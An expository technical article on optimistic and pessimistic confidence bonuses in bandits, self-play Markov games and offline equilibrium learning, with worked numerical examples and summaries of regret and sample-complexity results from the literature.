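# Optimistic bonus terms in offline equilibrium learning

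## Games, equilibrium gaps and confidence bonuses

Offline equilibrium learning uses a fixed record of past play to find stable strategies for the players of a game, meaning that no player would gain by switching strategy alone. The learner does not know the payoffs in advance and cannot play the game to discover them. The problem draws on game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions from observed rewards. Learning from fixed records is useful because collecting new data can be costly or dangerous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives clinical trials, online advertising and autonomous systems as examples.

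Payoffs estimated from a finite dataset have some error. Many algorithms account for this error with a bonus, a term that grows with uncertainty, which they add to or subtract from the estimate. Adding the bonus is called optimism, and the UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm does this as it learns by trying actions. Subtracting it is called pessimism and is usually recommended when the data are fixed, though some offline algorithms for games still add a bonus.

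### Games in one round

The simplest game lasts one round. It has m players, and player j has A_j actions. All players choose at the same time, and their choices form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_m). Each player then receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on the joint action and may be partly random. Player j's average reward is r_j(a).

The number of joint actions is the product A_1 × A_2 × … × A_m, which grows exponentially with the number of players. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calls this the curse of multiagents. Ten players with ten actions each have a hundred individual actions in total but ten billion joint actions.

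A mixed strategy π_j is a probability distribution over player j's actions, and a joint strategy π = (π_1, …, π_m) lists one for each player. The players draw their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. V_j(π) is player j's expected reward when everyone follows π, and π_−j is the strategies of everyone except j.

A best response of player j to π_−j is a strategy that gives j the highest expected reward while the other players keep playing π_−j. Some best response always plays a single action with certainty, because a mixed strategy's expected reward is a weighted average of its actions' expected rewards and cannot exceed the largest of them. So in a known one-round game, checking a player's actions one at a time is enough to find how much that player could gain by switching strategies.

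At a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the others', and so no unilateral deviation (a change by one player alone) pays. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, though it may exist only in mixed strategies. An algorithm working from data can hope only to come close, and the equilibrium gap measures how close. One version adds up what the players could gain by deviating alone:

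Gap_sum(π) = Σ_j [ max over π′_j of V_j(π′_j, π_−j) − V_j(π) ]

The other version, Gap_max(π), takes the largest of these m gains. Both are zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; player 1 receives 1 if the coins match, and player 2 receives 1 if they differ. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability 0.6 and player 2 with probability 0.7. The coins match with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so player 1 expects 0.54 and player 2 expects 0.46. Player 1 could earn 0.70 by always showing heads, a gain of 0.16. Player 2 could earn 0.60 by always showing tails, a gain of 0.14. The equilibrium gap is 0.30 if defined as the sum of these gains and 0.16 if defined as the larger one. It is zero only when both players show heads half the time.

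Papers use both versions of the equilibrium gap. Cui and Du (2022) take the sum in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*. Jin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues take the maximum, as do Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*. For m players, the sum is at least the maximum and at most m times the maximum. The choice hardly matters with two players, but with ten, a guarantee of ε on the maximum allows a sum of up to 10ε. Error bounds from different papers can therefore be compared directly only after checking which gap each one bounds.

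### Zero-sum games and weaker equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A single payoff V(μ, ν) then describes the game: player 1 picks μ to make it large and player 2 picks ν to make it small. Matching pennies is of this kind once one subtracts a constant from the rewards, which changes nobody's gain from deviating. The usual measure of distance from equilibrium in these games is the duality gap:

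Gap(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)

This is the sum version of the equilibrium gap, because V(μ, ν) enters the two players' gains with opposite signs and cancels. For the strategies above it is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, as before. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) starts from the fact that a zero-sum game's equilibrium value V* is unique and always lies between the two terms of the duality gap. In general-sum games, different Nash equilibria can give the same player quite different rewards, so it matters which of them the data describe.

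A second difficulty in general-sum games is that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so researchers expect no efficient algorithm even when every payoff is known. Much of the theory therefore uses two weaker notions, in which the players may coordinate through a shared random signal that recommends an action to each player. In a correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by using a fixed rule to replace recommended actions with others. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player can gain by ignoring the signal and playing a strategy of their own. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

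### Games with states

Most of the results concern Markov games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which can last more than one round. A Markov game has S states and runs for H steps, called its horizon. At step h, the players see the current state s, choose a joint action a and receive their rewards. The game then moves to state s′ with transition probability P_h(s′ | s, a). A strategy now gives a distribution over actions for every state and step, and a player's value is the expected total reward over all H steps. The one-round game is the case with one state and H = 1. When the rewards and transitions are known, backward induction finds an equilibrium. At step H, each state holds an ordinary one-round game, and solving it gives each player's value at that state. At the step before, the payoff of a joint action is its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state,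 so each state again holds a one-round game. Repeating this back to step 1 gives an equilibrium of the whole game. The same procedure gives the value of player j's best response if the other players' strategies are held fixed and j maximises at each state. The equilibrium gap is defined as before, with expected total rewards from the initial state in place of single rewards.

### The dataset and its counts

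An offline dataset is a list of previously collected records that the learner cannot add to. In a Markov game, each record contains a step, a state, the players' joint action, their rewards and the next state. The players who produced the records may have followed any strategies, and the learner need not know which.

The count n(s, a) is the number of records in which the players took joint action a in state s. A finite-horizon Markov game needs a separate count n_h(s, a) for each step h, while a one-round game has only one state and needs only n(a). Each pair (s, a) with at least one record is a cell. The natural estimate of a cell's mean reward is the average of the rewards recorded there, and the frequencies of the next states in those records estimate the transitions. For a pair with no records, we know only that the mean reward lies between 0 and 1.

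The statistics are much simpler when the records are independent. Cui and Du assume this in their paper on strategy-wise bonuses. They note that when the data come from whole plays of the game, one can select a subset of records that satisfies the assumption and has the same order of size as the full dataset.

### A bonus from Hoeffding's inequality

How far can the mean of n recorded rewards be from the truth? Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 gives an answer that requires no knowledge of the reward distribution beyond its range. In the two-sided form of MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, applied to n independent rewards between 0 and 1 with sum X, it reads:

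P( |X − E[X]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / n)

If the sum is off by t, the mean is off by β = t/n. The probability that the mean of one cell misses the true value by β or more is therefore at most 2 exp(−2nβ²).

A learner who compares k cells needs all k estimates to be good at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so it suffices to allow each cell a failure probability of δ/k. Setting 2 exp(−2nβ²) equal to δ/k and solving for β gives

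β = √( log(2k/δ) / (2n) )

with the natural logarithm. Each cell has its own n and therefore its own β. With probability at least 1 − δ, every true mean lies within β of its estimate, and β is the half-width of a confidence interval. Adding β to the estimate gives the upper end of the interval, the optimistic value; subtracting it gives the pessimistic value.

Suppose two players have two actions each and a dataset covers three of the four joint actions, so k = 3. Let δ = 0.05, so that log(2k/δ) = log 120 ≈ 4.79. For a joint action with n = 240 records, the confidence interval has half-width √(4.79/480) ≈ 0.10. Quadrupling the records to n = 960 halves this to √(4.79/1920) ≈ 0.05.

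The number of cells affects the interval's width in two ways. Its effect through the logarithm is small. Going from 3 cells to 3,000 at 240 records each widens the interval only from 0.10 to about 0.16. The larger effect comes from dividing the records among the cells. If a fixed dataset covers k cells evenly, each cell gets a fraction 1/k of the records, and the half-width grows with √k. Having 240 records for every joint action of the ten players with ten actions each would take 2.4 trillion records. This is why the way a bonus depends on joint actions matters so much in games.

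In a Markov game the learner must also allow for error in the transitions. It has to estimate the average future reward over next states, which can be as large as the number of steps left. Chen and colleagues' bound for this case has the same form as β above, multiplied by the largest future value, but it requires the future values to be independent of the records used to estimate the transition. Backward induction on a single dataset breaks this condition because the values of later steps come from the same records. The simplest algorithm in Cui and Du's zero-sum paper avoids the problem by splitting the dataset at random into H equal parts, one for each step, which leaves only 1/H of the data for each.

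The constants in the bonus depend on the assumptions about the rewards. For rewards with normally distributed noise of variance 1, Chen and colleagues use √(2 log(4A/δ)/n) for a choice among A actions, which is about twice as wide as the formula for rewards in [0,1]. Hoeffding's bound is also conservative because it depends only on the range of the rewards, so a reward that is nearly always 0.5 gets the same interval as one that jumps between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance and gives narrower intervals for steady rewards, and many of the sharper results in the field rely on it. Its intervals still shrink as 1/√n wherever the reward varies.

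### What happens to an optimistic mistake

Suppose a single decision-maker has k = 3 options, again with δ = 0.05. The first option has 960 records and an estimated reward of 0.70. The second has 10 records and an estimated reward of 0.50, which is correct. The bonus is 0.05 for the first and 0.49 for the second, so their optimistic values are 0.75 and 0.99. An optimistic decision-maker therefore prefers the second to the first, although it is worse by 0.20.

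If the decision-maker can keep playing, this mistake causes only a small loss. Each try adds a record, and if the average stays at 0.50, the optimistic value of the second option falls below 0.75 once it has 39 records. The learner then returns to the first option, having lost about 0.20 in each of 29 rounds. An algorithm that checks its intervals after every round needs a somewhat larger logarithm, so it takes slightly longer to return. With a fixed dataset, the second option stays at 10 records, so a decision-maker who acts on the optimistic value loses 0.20 every time and gets no new records that could correct the mistake. Using the pessimistic values, 0.65 and 0.01, the decision-maker would have chosen the first option from the start.

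*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and later texts describe this as a basic property of the offline setting. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* places exploration outside the algorithm's scope, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of unrealistically high predicted values for actions outside the data, where nothing corrects them. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) proved a general bound on the loss in which a single large overestimate of any option can be enough to do serious damage. Underestimates do much less harm, provided the estimate of at least one good option is not far too low.

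The equilibrium gap is the difference between what a player could get by deviating and what the player gets, and both values are estimated from the same imperfect data. To be sure the gap is small, a learner must avoid underestimating what a deviation would earn and overestimating what the player gets. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute optimistic as well as pessimistic values, while the single-agent method they build on needs only pessimistic ones. Cui and Du, who had added a bonus to the value of best responses in their paper on strategy-wise bonuses, wrote that to their knowledge nobody had used optimism in an offline algorithm before. An offline learner gets no new play to correct the bonus, so if the bonus is safe, the reason must differ from the one that makes optimism safe for a learner who explores.

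## The UCB bonus and learning by exploration, 1985 to 2021

Work on the bandit problem proved that optimistic mistakes do limited harm to a learner who explores. In this problem, the learner chooses one of k options in each of T rounds and sees only the reward of the chosen option. The learner's regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) studied strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in a given class. They proved that, for large T, such a strategy must try each inferior option at least about log T / D times, where D measures how easy it is to tell the option's rewards from those of the best one. For win-or-lose rewards with chances near one half, D is about 2Δ², where Δ is the difference between the best mean reward and the option's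 mean reward. They also constructed strategies that match this rate by using upper confidence bounds, but the bounds were hard to compute and the guarantee held only in the limit of large T.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave a much simpler rule called UCB1, with a guarantee for every T. It applies to rewards between 0 and 1. The learner tries each option once and then, in round t, chooses the option with the largest index

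x̄_i + √( 2 ln t / n_i )

where x̄_i is the average reward of option i so far and n_i is the number of times the learner has chosen it. The second term is the bonus, β_i. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n_i rewards exceeds the true mean by this much with probability at most 1/t⁴. The bonus of a neglected option rises slowly with t, so the learner never gives up on any option for good.

### Why UCB1 makes few mistakes

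Suppose that in round t every true mean lies within its bonus of the estimate, and that the learner nevertheless chooses an inferior option i. Write μ* for the best mean and μ_i for the mean of option i. Then

μ* ≤ index of the best option ≤ index of option i = x̄_i + β_i ≤ μ_i + 2β_i

The first inequality holds because the index is optimistic, the second because the learner chose i, and the last because x̄_i is at most β_i above μ_i. The shortfall Δ_i = μ* − μ_i is therefore at most 2β_i, so the learner can choose a bad option only while its bonus is at least half its shortfall. Substituting the formula for the bonus gives n_i ≤ 8 ln t / Δ_i².

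The argument so far has used no new data, and the same inequalities hold for a fixed dataset and any valid bonus. But with a fixed dataset they put no useful limit on the loss, because the bonus stays the same no matter how often the decision-maker repeats the mistake.

Each time the learner chooses option i, it gets a new observation, so n_i rises by one and the bonus shrinks. After about 8 ln T / Δ_i² choices, the bonus is less than half the shortfall Δ_i, and the learner cannot choose i again while the intervals hold. Rounds in which an interval fails add at most about four choices on average. Each choice of option i loses Δ_i in expected reward, so the total expected loss from option i is about 8 ln T / Δ_i.

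With a shortfall of 0.2, the learner chooses the bad option at most about 1,850 times in 10,000 rounds and about 2,770 times in a million. Its loss over a million rounds is at most about 550, compared with 100,000 for a learner who chooses between the two options at random.

This bound is loose when the shortfalls are tiny, but each mistake then adds little regret. A second way of counting covers this case. The regret in each round is at most twice the bonus of the chosen option. An option's bonuses are proportional to 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on as its count grows, and N such terms add up to at most 2√N. When k options share T rounds, the total is at most 2√(kT), so the regret is at most of order √(kT log T) whatever the shortfalls are. The proofs for games add up bonuses in the same way.

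### Matrix games against an opponent

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, extended UCB to a one-round zero-sum game that two players repeat many times without knowing the payoffs. After each round both players see the joint action and a noisy payoff. The learner has A_1 actions, the opponent has A_2, and the learner adds this bonus to the estimated payoff of each joint action:

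√( 2 log(2T²A_1A_2) / n )

The learner then plays the mixed strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff in this optimistic matrix. Regret here is T times the game's value V*, minus the learner's total reward.

The optimistic matrix is at least as large as the true one in every cell, so its value is at least V*. The learner's strategy guarantees this value in the optimistic matrix against every opponent. The learner's true reward can therefore fall below V* by at most the difference between the two matrices, averaged over the cells that the players use, which is at most twice the average bonus. Adding up the bonuses over the A_1 × A_2 cells gives a regret of order √(A_1A_2T), up to logarithms, against any opponent.

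The opponent's actions partly determine which data the learner sees. If the opponent never plays some action, the learner never sees the cells for that action, and their bonuses stay large. This doesn't increase the regret, because only the bonuses of cells that come up in play contribute to it. The learner can therefore have low regret against one opponent without learning the whole game.

The optimism also has to be reliable in every round. O'Donoghue and colleagues showed this with Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible payoff matrix at random each round and plays as if it were correct. In their example, the payoff in one cell is either 1 or −1, each with prior probability one half, and the true value is 1. The opponent always plays the action that avoids this cell, so the learner never discovers its value. In half the rounds the learner draws the wrong matrix and mixes evenly between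 two actions, one of which loses 1 against this opponent. The learner therefore keeps losing 1 in a quarter of all rounds. In a bandit problem, a wrong draw that leads to a large loss also brings new information, but here the opponent can prevent that.

UCB also loses its logarithmic regret when it moves from bandits to games. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023) proved in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* that the matrix-game version can suffer regret of order √T even when each player has two actions and the payoffs are far apart. In their example the learner receives 2/3 if both players choose their first action, 1/3 if both choose their second and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium the learner plays the first action one third of the time. The opponent plays close to equilibrium for about T/2 rounds and then switches to best responses. By then the bonuses are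 of order √(log T / T), but they are unequal because the players have used some cells more than others. This pushes the learner's probability for the first action slightly below one third, an error the opponent can exploit in each remaining round. Such small errors stop mattering in a bandit problem once the bonuses are below half the gap between the best arm and the others, but the probabilities of a mixed equilibrium shift with every small error in the payoffs.

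Exp3, a bandit method for rewards that an adversary may change, also avoids estimating the matrix and uses only the learner's own actions and rewards. *Randomised Optimism via Competitive Co-Evolution for Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists regret bounds of order √(TK log K) for Exp3 and √(K²T) for UCB when each player has K actions. O'Donoghue and colleagues nevertheless found that the optimistic algorithms did better than Exp3 on randomly generated games. *Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines optimism with adversarial learning. The learner uses the opponent's observed action to compute an optimistic reward for each of its own actions, then passes these rewards to an adversarial algorithm.

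### Self-play and the certificate

In self-play the learner controls both players, and its goal is to find an equilibrium rather than to earn rewards against an opponent. Bai and Jin (2020) gave the first self-play algorithm for zero-sum Markov games with regret of order √T without assuming that the players can easily reach every state, in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*. Regret here is the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the strategies played in each episode (a complete play of the game).

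Player 1 wants a high value and player 2 a low one, so the learner keeps an upper and a lower estimate for each state and joint action. A natural first idea is to let player 1 maximise the upper estimate while player 2 minimises the lower one. As Bai and Jin point out, this does not yet define an algorithm, because each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Their algorithm, VI-ULCB, finds both strategies together. Before each episode it works backwards from the last step and computes

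Q_up(s, a, b) = min{ r̂ + average of V_up at the next state + β, H }

Q_low(s, a, b) = max{ r̂ + average of V_low at the next state − β, 0 }

where a and b are the two players' actions, r̂ is the estimated reward and the averages use the estimated transitions. The bonus β is proportional to H√(S/n), up to logarithms, with n the count for that step, state and joint action. Each state now holds a one-round game in which player 1 tries to make Q_up large and player 2 tries to make Q_low small. The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium (μ, ν) of this game, and V_up(s) and V_low(s) are the averages of Q_up and Q_low under it. The learner then plays one episode with these strategies and updates the counts.

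With high probability, in every episode,

V_up(s_1) ≥ max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) and V_low(s_1) ≤ min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′)

where s_1 is the initial state. Subtracting gives Gap(μ, ν) ≤ V_up(s_1) − V_low(s_1). The difference is a certificate: the learner can compute it without knowing the game, and it bounds how much the players could gain by deviating from the strategies just computed.

The proof is by induction from the last step. Suppose V_up at the next step is at least what player 1 could earn there by best responding to ν. The bonus covers the error in the estimated rewards and transitions, so Q_up is at least the true value of taking each joint action and then having player 1 best respond to ν. Since μ is player 1's best response to ν when the payoffs are Q_up, V_up(s) is the largest average of Q_up that player 1 can obtain against ν. This is at least the value of the true best response.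 The argument for V_low is the same with the players exchanged.

Knowing only upper and lower bounds on the equilibrium value V* would not be enough, because a learner could know that V* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 without knowing how badly a particular strategy would do against an opponent who responds to it.

A one-round example illustrates the certificate. Suppose player 1 receives 0.7 on average when two coins match and 0.3 when they differ, and that the estimates are correct. The learner has 15 records of heads–heads and 240 of every other joint action. With four cells and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's formula gives a bonus of about 0.41 for heads–heads and 0.10 for the others. The upper payoffs are 1 for heads–heads (after the cap), 0.8 for tails–tails and 0.4 for a mismatch, and the lower payoffs are 0.29, 0.6 and 0.2. In the equilibrium of the resulting game, player 1 shows heads 82% of the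 time and player 2 shows heads 40% of the time. The upper value is 0.64 and the lower value is 0.27, so the certificate, their difference, is 0.37. The true gap of these strategies is about 0.17.

Under these strategies, both players show heads at the same time in 33% of rounds, compared with 25% at the true equilibrium, so the algorithm plays the cell with the fewest records more often. Once heads–heads also has 240 records with the same average, each player shows heads and tails equally often and the certificate falls to 0.20.

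### From the certificate to a number of episodes

Bai and Jin bound the regret by tracking the difference V_up − V_low along an episode. At each visited state, it is at most the difference at the next visited state, plus four bonuses, plus random noise that averages to zero. Over a whole episode, the certificate is at most about four times the sum of the bonuses at the cells the players visited. Summing over all episodes, as for the bandit, gives a regret of order √(H³S²A_1A_2T), where T is now the total number of steps. Reaching an average gap of ε therefore takes about H⁴S²A_1A_2/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

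The product A_1A_2 appears because the algorithm keeps a separate count for each joint action. When the players take turns, only one of them acts at each step, so the larger of A_1 and A_2 replaces the product.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, reduced the other factors with the Optimistic Nash-VI algorithm. Bai and Jin's bonus contains √S because it must cover the transition error for every possible next-step value function. Liu and colleagues use a smaller bonus, whose main term does not grow with S, and add a second bonus equal to c/H times the estimated average of V_up − V_low at the next state, for a constant c. The second bonus is large only where the later steps are still uncertain. It multiplies the error by about 1 + c/H per step, which is at most a constant factor over H steps. With variance-based bonuses,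 the algorithm needs about H³SA_1A_2/ε² episodes for small ε. They compare this with a lower bound of order H³S(A_1 + A_2)/ε². With ten actions per player, the action factor is 100 in the algorithm's bound and 20 in the lower bound.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm also runs in polynomial time. The one-round game in VI-ULCB is not zero-sum, because the players use different payoffs, so finding its Nash equilibrium can be hard. Liu and colleagues instead use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which a linear program can find. The certificate still holds because its proof requires only that neither player gains by switching to an independent strategy. After the last episode, the algorithm returns each player's own part of the joint strategy from the episode with the smallest certificate.

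For m players, Liu and colleagues proved that a similar algorithm finds an ε-approximate equilibrium (Nash, correlated or coarse correlated) in about H⁴S²A_1A_2⋯A_m/ε² episodes. The Nash version must solve a general one-round game at every state, which may take exponential time. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach to games in which each player has several rewards, with a sample bound of the same form.

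### Escaping the product with V-learning

V-learning, the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, avoids the product by never estimating the value of a joint action. Each player j keeps only a value V_h(s) for each step and state, and runs a separate adversarial bandit algorithm there to choose an action. From player j's point of view, the other players are part of a changing environment. On the t-th visit to a state, the player updates

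V_h(s) ← (1 − α_t) V_h(s) + α_t ( r + V_{h+1}(s′) + β_t ), with α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t)

and caps the result at the largest possible remaining reward. The bonus β_t is proportional to √(H³A_j/t), so it depends on the number of visits to the state and on the player's own number of actions. It does not depend on how often a particular joint action occurred.

Adversarial bandit algorithms guarantee that, averaged over many visits, a player does almost as well as with the best single action against what the others actually played. If every player has this guarantee, none could have gained much by switching to a fixed action, so their past joint play forms an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. To reproduce that play, the players need only share a random seed that selects the same past episodes for all of them.

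V-learning finds an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions of any one player. This bound has one more factor of H than the bound of Liu and colleagues, but for ten players with ten actions each, its action factor is 10 instead of ten billion. Jin and colleagues write that value iteration requires "at least" the larger number of episodes, but Liu and colleagues proved that this number suffices, so the comparison is between two upper bounds.

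For correlated equilibria, A² replaces A. The guarantee covers Nash equilibria only in two-player zero-sum games, where each player can use their own part of the result independently. With more players or general rewards, the players need the shared seed, because without it their policies may no longer form an equilibrium.

The method depends heavily on fresh play. The bandit algorithms choose each action from their current strategy and see how it does against the other players' current strategies. A fixed dataset shows only how actions did against the strategies of the people or programs that produced it.

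### Certificates without new play

The certificate holds without exploration. Its proof requires only confidence intervals that contain the true values and a pair of strategies computed from them as above. The proof does not depend on who collected the records or whether more will arrive. In the coin example, the bound of 0.37 is valid for someone who has the same records and can never play again.

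With fixed data, the certificate is no longer guaranteed to become small. The guarantee relies on the learner playing the strategies whose certificate it has just computed. Playing them visits the cells whose bonuses make up the certificate, and each visit adds a record and shrinks a bonus. Without new data, the strategies may rely on cells that the dataset hardly contains, and the bound then stays at 0.37 or worse. Offline methods can still use the bound, but the data must already cover the relevant cells.

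A learner who can explore first can collect such data on purpose. Liu and colleagues also studied VI-Zero, an algorithm that ignores rewards while it collects data. The bonus is its only incentive, and both players cooperate to reach uncertain cells. After about H⁴SA_1A_2/ε² episodes, any Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true one, so computing the equilibrium requires no bonus. The same data can be used for many reward functions, and the number of episodes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of reward functions. Liu and colleagues also proved that every algorithm that explores without seeing rewards needs at least on the order of H²SA_1A_2/ε² episodes on some games, so the dependence on the product of the action counts is unavoidable in this setting.

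## Optimism and pessimism with fixed data: one decision-maker, 2020 to 2026

The certificate in a game bounds what the players could gain by deviating. A single decision-maker with a fixed dataset has the simpler task of choosing a strategy with a high value, and textbooks and surveys nearly all recommend pessimism for it. Chen and colleagues describe optimism as "inherently inapplicable" to offline learning, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "counterproductive". *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls pessimism the "generic recipe" for offline decisions. A short proof supports this advice, but researchers have proved that optimistic rules do about as well in the worst case, so the advantage of pessimism depends on which cases matter.

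### Twice the bonus of the best option

Suppose that the true mean μ_i of every option lies within its bonus β_i of its estimated mean x̄_i. The LCB (lower confidence bound) rule chooses the option L with the highest pessimistic value, x̄_i − β_i. Let * stand for the option that is truly best. Then

μ_L ≥ x̄_L − β_L ≥ x̄_* − β_* ≥ μ_* − 2β_*

L's true mean is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best option's pessimistic value, x̄_* − β_*. Since x̄_* is at most β_* below μ_*, choosing L loses at most 2β_*, twice the best option's bonus.

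The argument works for any option i, not only the best option *. It gives μ_L ≥ μ_i − 2β_i, so the LCB rule does nearly as well as every option that has many records. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard the inequality as folklore and note that it follows the same logic as the proofs for UCB. Those proofs, however, limit the loss to twice the bonus of the option the rule chooses, and a large bonus makes an optimistic rule more likely to choose an option.

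Suppose option A has an average reward of 0.6 over 900 records, option B has 0.5 over 9 records, and the bonus is 1/√n. The bonuses are 0.03 for A and 0.33 for B. The optimistic values are 0.63 and 0.83, so UCB picks B. The pessimistic values are 0.57 and 0.17, so LCB picks A. Choosing A is a mistake only if B is truly better, and the loss is then at most 0.27, which is B's optimistic value minus A's pessimistic value. By the same calculation, the loss from choosing B could be as high as 0.47.

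LCB secures the highest guaranteed reward, but it does not always minimize the largest possible loss relative to the better option. Suppose the two averages are swapped, so that A has 0.5 over 900 records and B has 0.6 over 9. LCB still picks A, because its pessimistic value is 0.47 against 0.27 for B. But B's true mean could now be as high as 0.93, so the loss from choosing A could reach 0.47, while the loss from choosing B could be at most 0.27. With two options, the one with the higher average always has the smaller worst-case loss, whatever the bonuses are. The case for pessimism therefore needs a further reason to care more about some situations than others.

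### Data on one good strategy

Datasets often contain many records of a good strategy and few of the bad ones. Even the greedy rule, which picks the highest estimate and uses no bonus, can then fail. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) describe a bandit problem in which the best option always gives a reward of 1/2, while every other option gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If the data contain a single record of a bad option, that record has a 1/4 chance of showing a reward of 1, in which case the greedy rule chooses the bad option over the best one. They prove that for any dataset size of at least 500, there is a problem in which more than 90% of the records, on average, are of the best option and the greedy rule still has an expected loss of nearly 0.3.

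Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, trace such failures to what they call spurious correlation. Each option's estimate is right on average, but the option with the highest estimate is often one whose estimate happens to be too high, and estimates based on the fewest records vary most. They split the loss of a greedy strategy into the overestimate of its own value and the underestimate of the optimal strategy's value. The second part is ordinary estimation error, because the optimal strategy does not depend on the data. The first part can be large even when every estimate is unbiased, because the greedy strategy is chosen using the data.

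Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, removes the overestimate. It applies to Markov decision processes, which are Markov games with one player. Like the self-play algorithms it works backwards from the last step, but it computes only a lower estimate:

Q(s, a) = r̂ + average of V at the next state − β(s, a)

The algorithm keeps Q between zero and the largest possible remaining reward, picks the action with the highest Q in each state, and takes that Q as V(s). If every bonus covers the error in its cell, no estimate of the chosen strategy is too high. The loss then comes only from underestimating the optimal strategy, and it is at most

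2 × (expected sum of β(s_h, a_h) over the steps h = 1, …, H)

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the optimal strategy would visit. This is the bandit inequality again, with the optimal strategy's whole path in place of the best option. Records of other strategies may be few or many without affecting the bound. The theorem also asks little of whoever collected the data. The records must come from the environment in question, but the collector may have chosen the actions in any way, even by adapting to earlier results. When rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, Jin, Yang and Wang proved that no algorithm can improve on this guarantee in the worst case by more than factors of d and H.

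Buckman and colleagues compared the guarantees with and without pessimism. If an algorithm treats the estimated environment as the true one, their bound on its loss contains the uncertainty about some good strategy plus the largest uncertainty about any strategy. Subtracting a fraction α of the full penalty multiplies the first term by 1 + α and the second by 1 − α, so full pessimism (α = 1) removes the requirement to know something about every strategy. The best α usually lies between 0 and 1.

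Buckman and colleagues argue that a bound requiring data on every strategy is not too cautious for real problems. Most tasks have an enormous number of bad strategies and few good ones, and no dataset can cover more than a small part of them. An algorithm without pessimism will probably overestimate several uncertain strategies and pick one of them, and most of these are bad. They also compare pessimism with imitation, which copies the data collector. If a dataset contains a few expert plays and many random ones, the random plays make imitation perform worse, while an algorithm that penalises uncertainty performs much as it would with the expert plays alone.

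In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) call the two requirements on the data all-policy coverage and single-policy coverage. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a strategy. In games, data from one equilibrium are not enough, because a learner must also know what payoffs the players could get by deviating from it.

### How much the best option's share matters

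Rashidinejad and colleagues measured single-policy coverage by C*, the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal strategy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data. For a bandit, C* is one divided by the best option's share of the records, so it is 1 if the collector always chose the best option and 10 if the collector chose it in one record out of ten.

With N records in total, the best option usually has at least N/(2C*) of them. Putting this count into Hoeffding's bonus and applying the LCB inequality bounds the loss by

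2√( C* log(2k/δ) / N )

where k is the number of options. With 100 options, δ = 0.05 and C* = 10, about 33,000 records guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with probability 90%. It doesn't matter how the collector divided the other nine tenths of the records among the 99 other options.

For C* of 2 or more, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no rule can improve on √(C*/N) in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, so LCB is minimax optimal there. When the best option has more than half the records, a rule that ignores rewards and picks the option with the most records does much better. The probability that it picks the wrong option falls exponentially in N. If the best option has an 80% share, the bound on this rule's expected loss after 100 records is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

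Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no choice of bonus lets LCB achieve both rates. A very large bonus makes LCB behave like the rule that picks the most common option, but then its loss at C* = 6 shrinks more slowly than 1/√N. A bonus small enough for C* = 6 gives too large a loss at C* = 1.5. So although UCB is optimal online, changing the sign of its bonus doesn't make LCB optimal offline.

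When the decision-maker instead faces at least two states, each with its own bandit problem, LCB's loss is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N, up to logarithms. This is the best possible rate for every C*, and LCB achieves it without knowing C* in advance. With data from a perfect expert (C* = 1), the square-root term is zero and the loss shrinks like S/N, as in imitation learning. For Markov decision processes, the upper and lower bounds match in N and S when the data are almost purely expert or when C* is above about 1.1. Rashidinejad and colleagues conjectured that LCB is also optimal in between.

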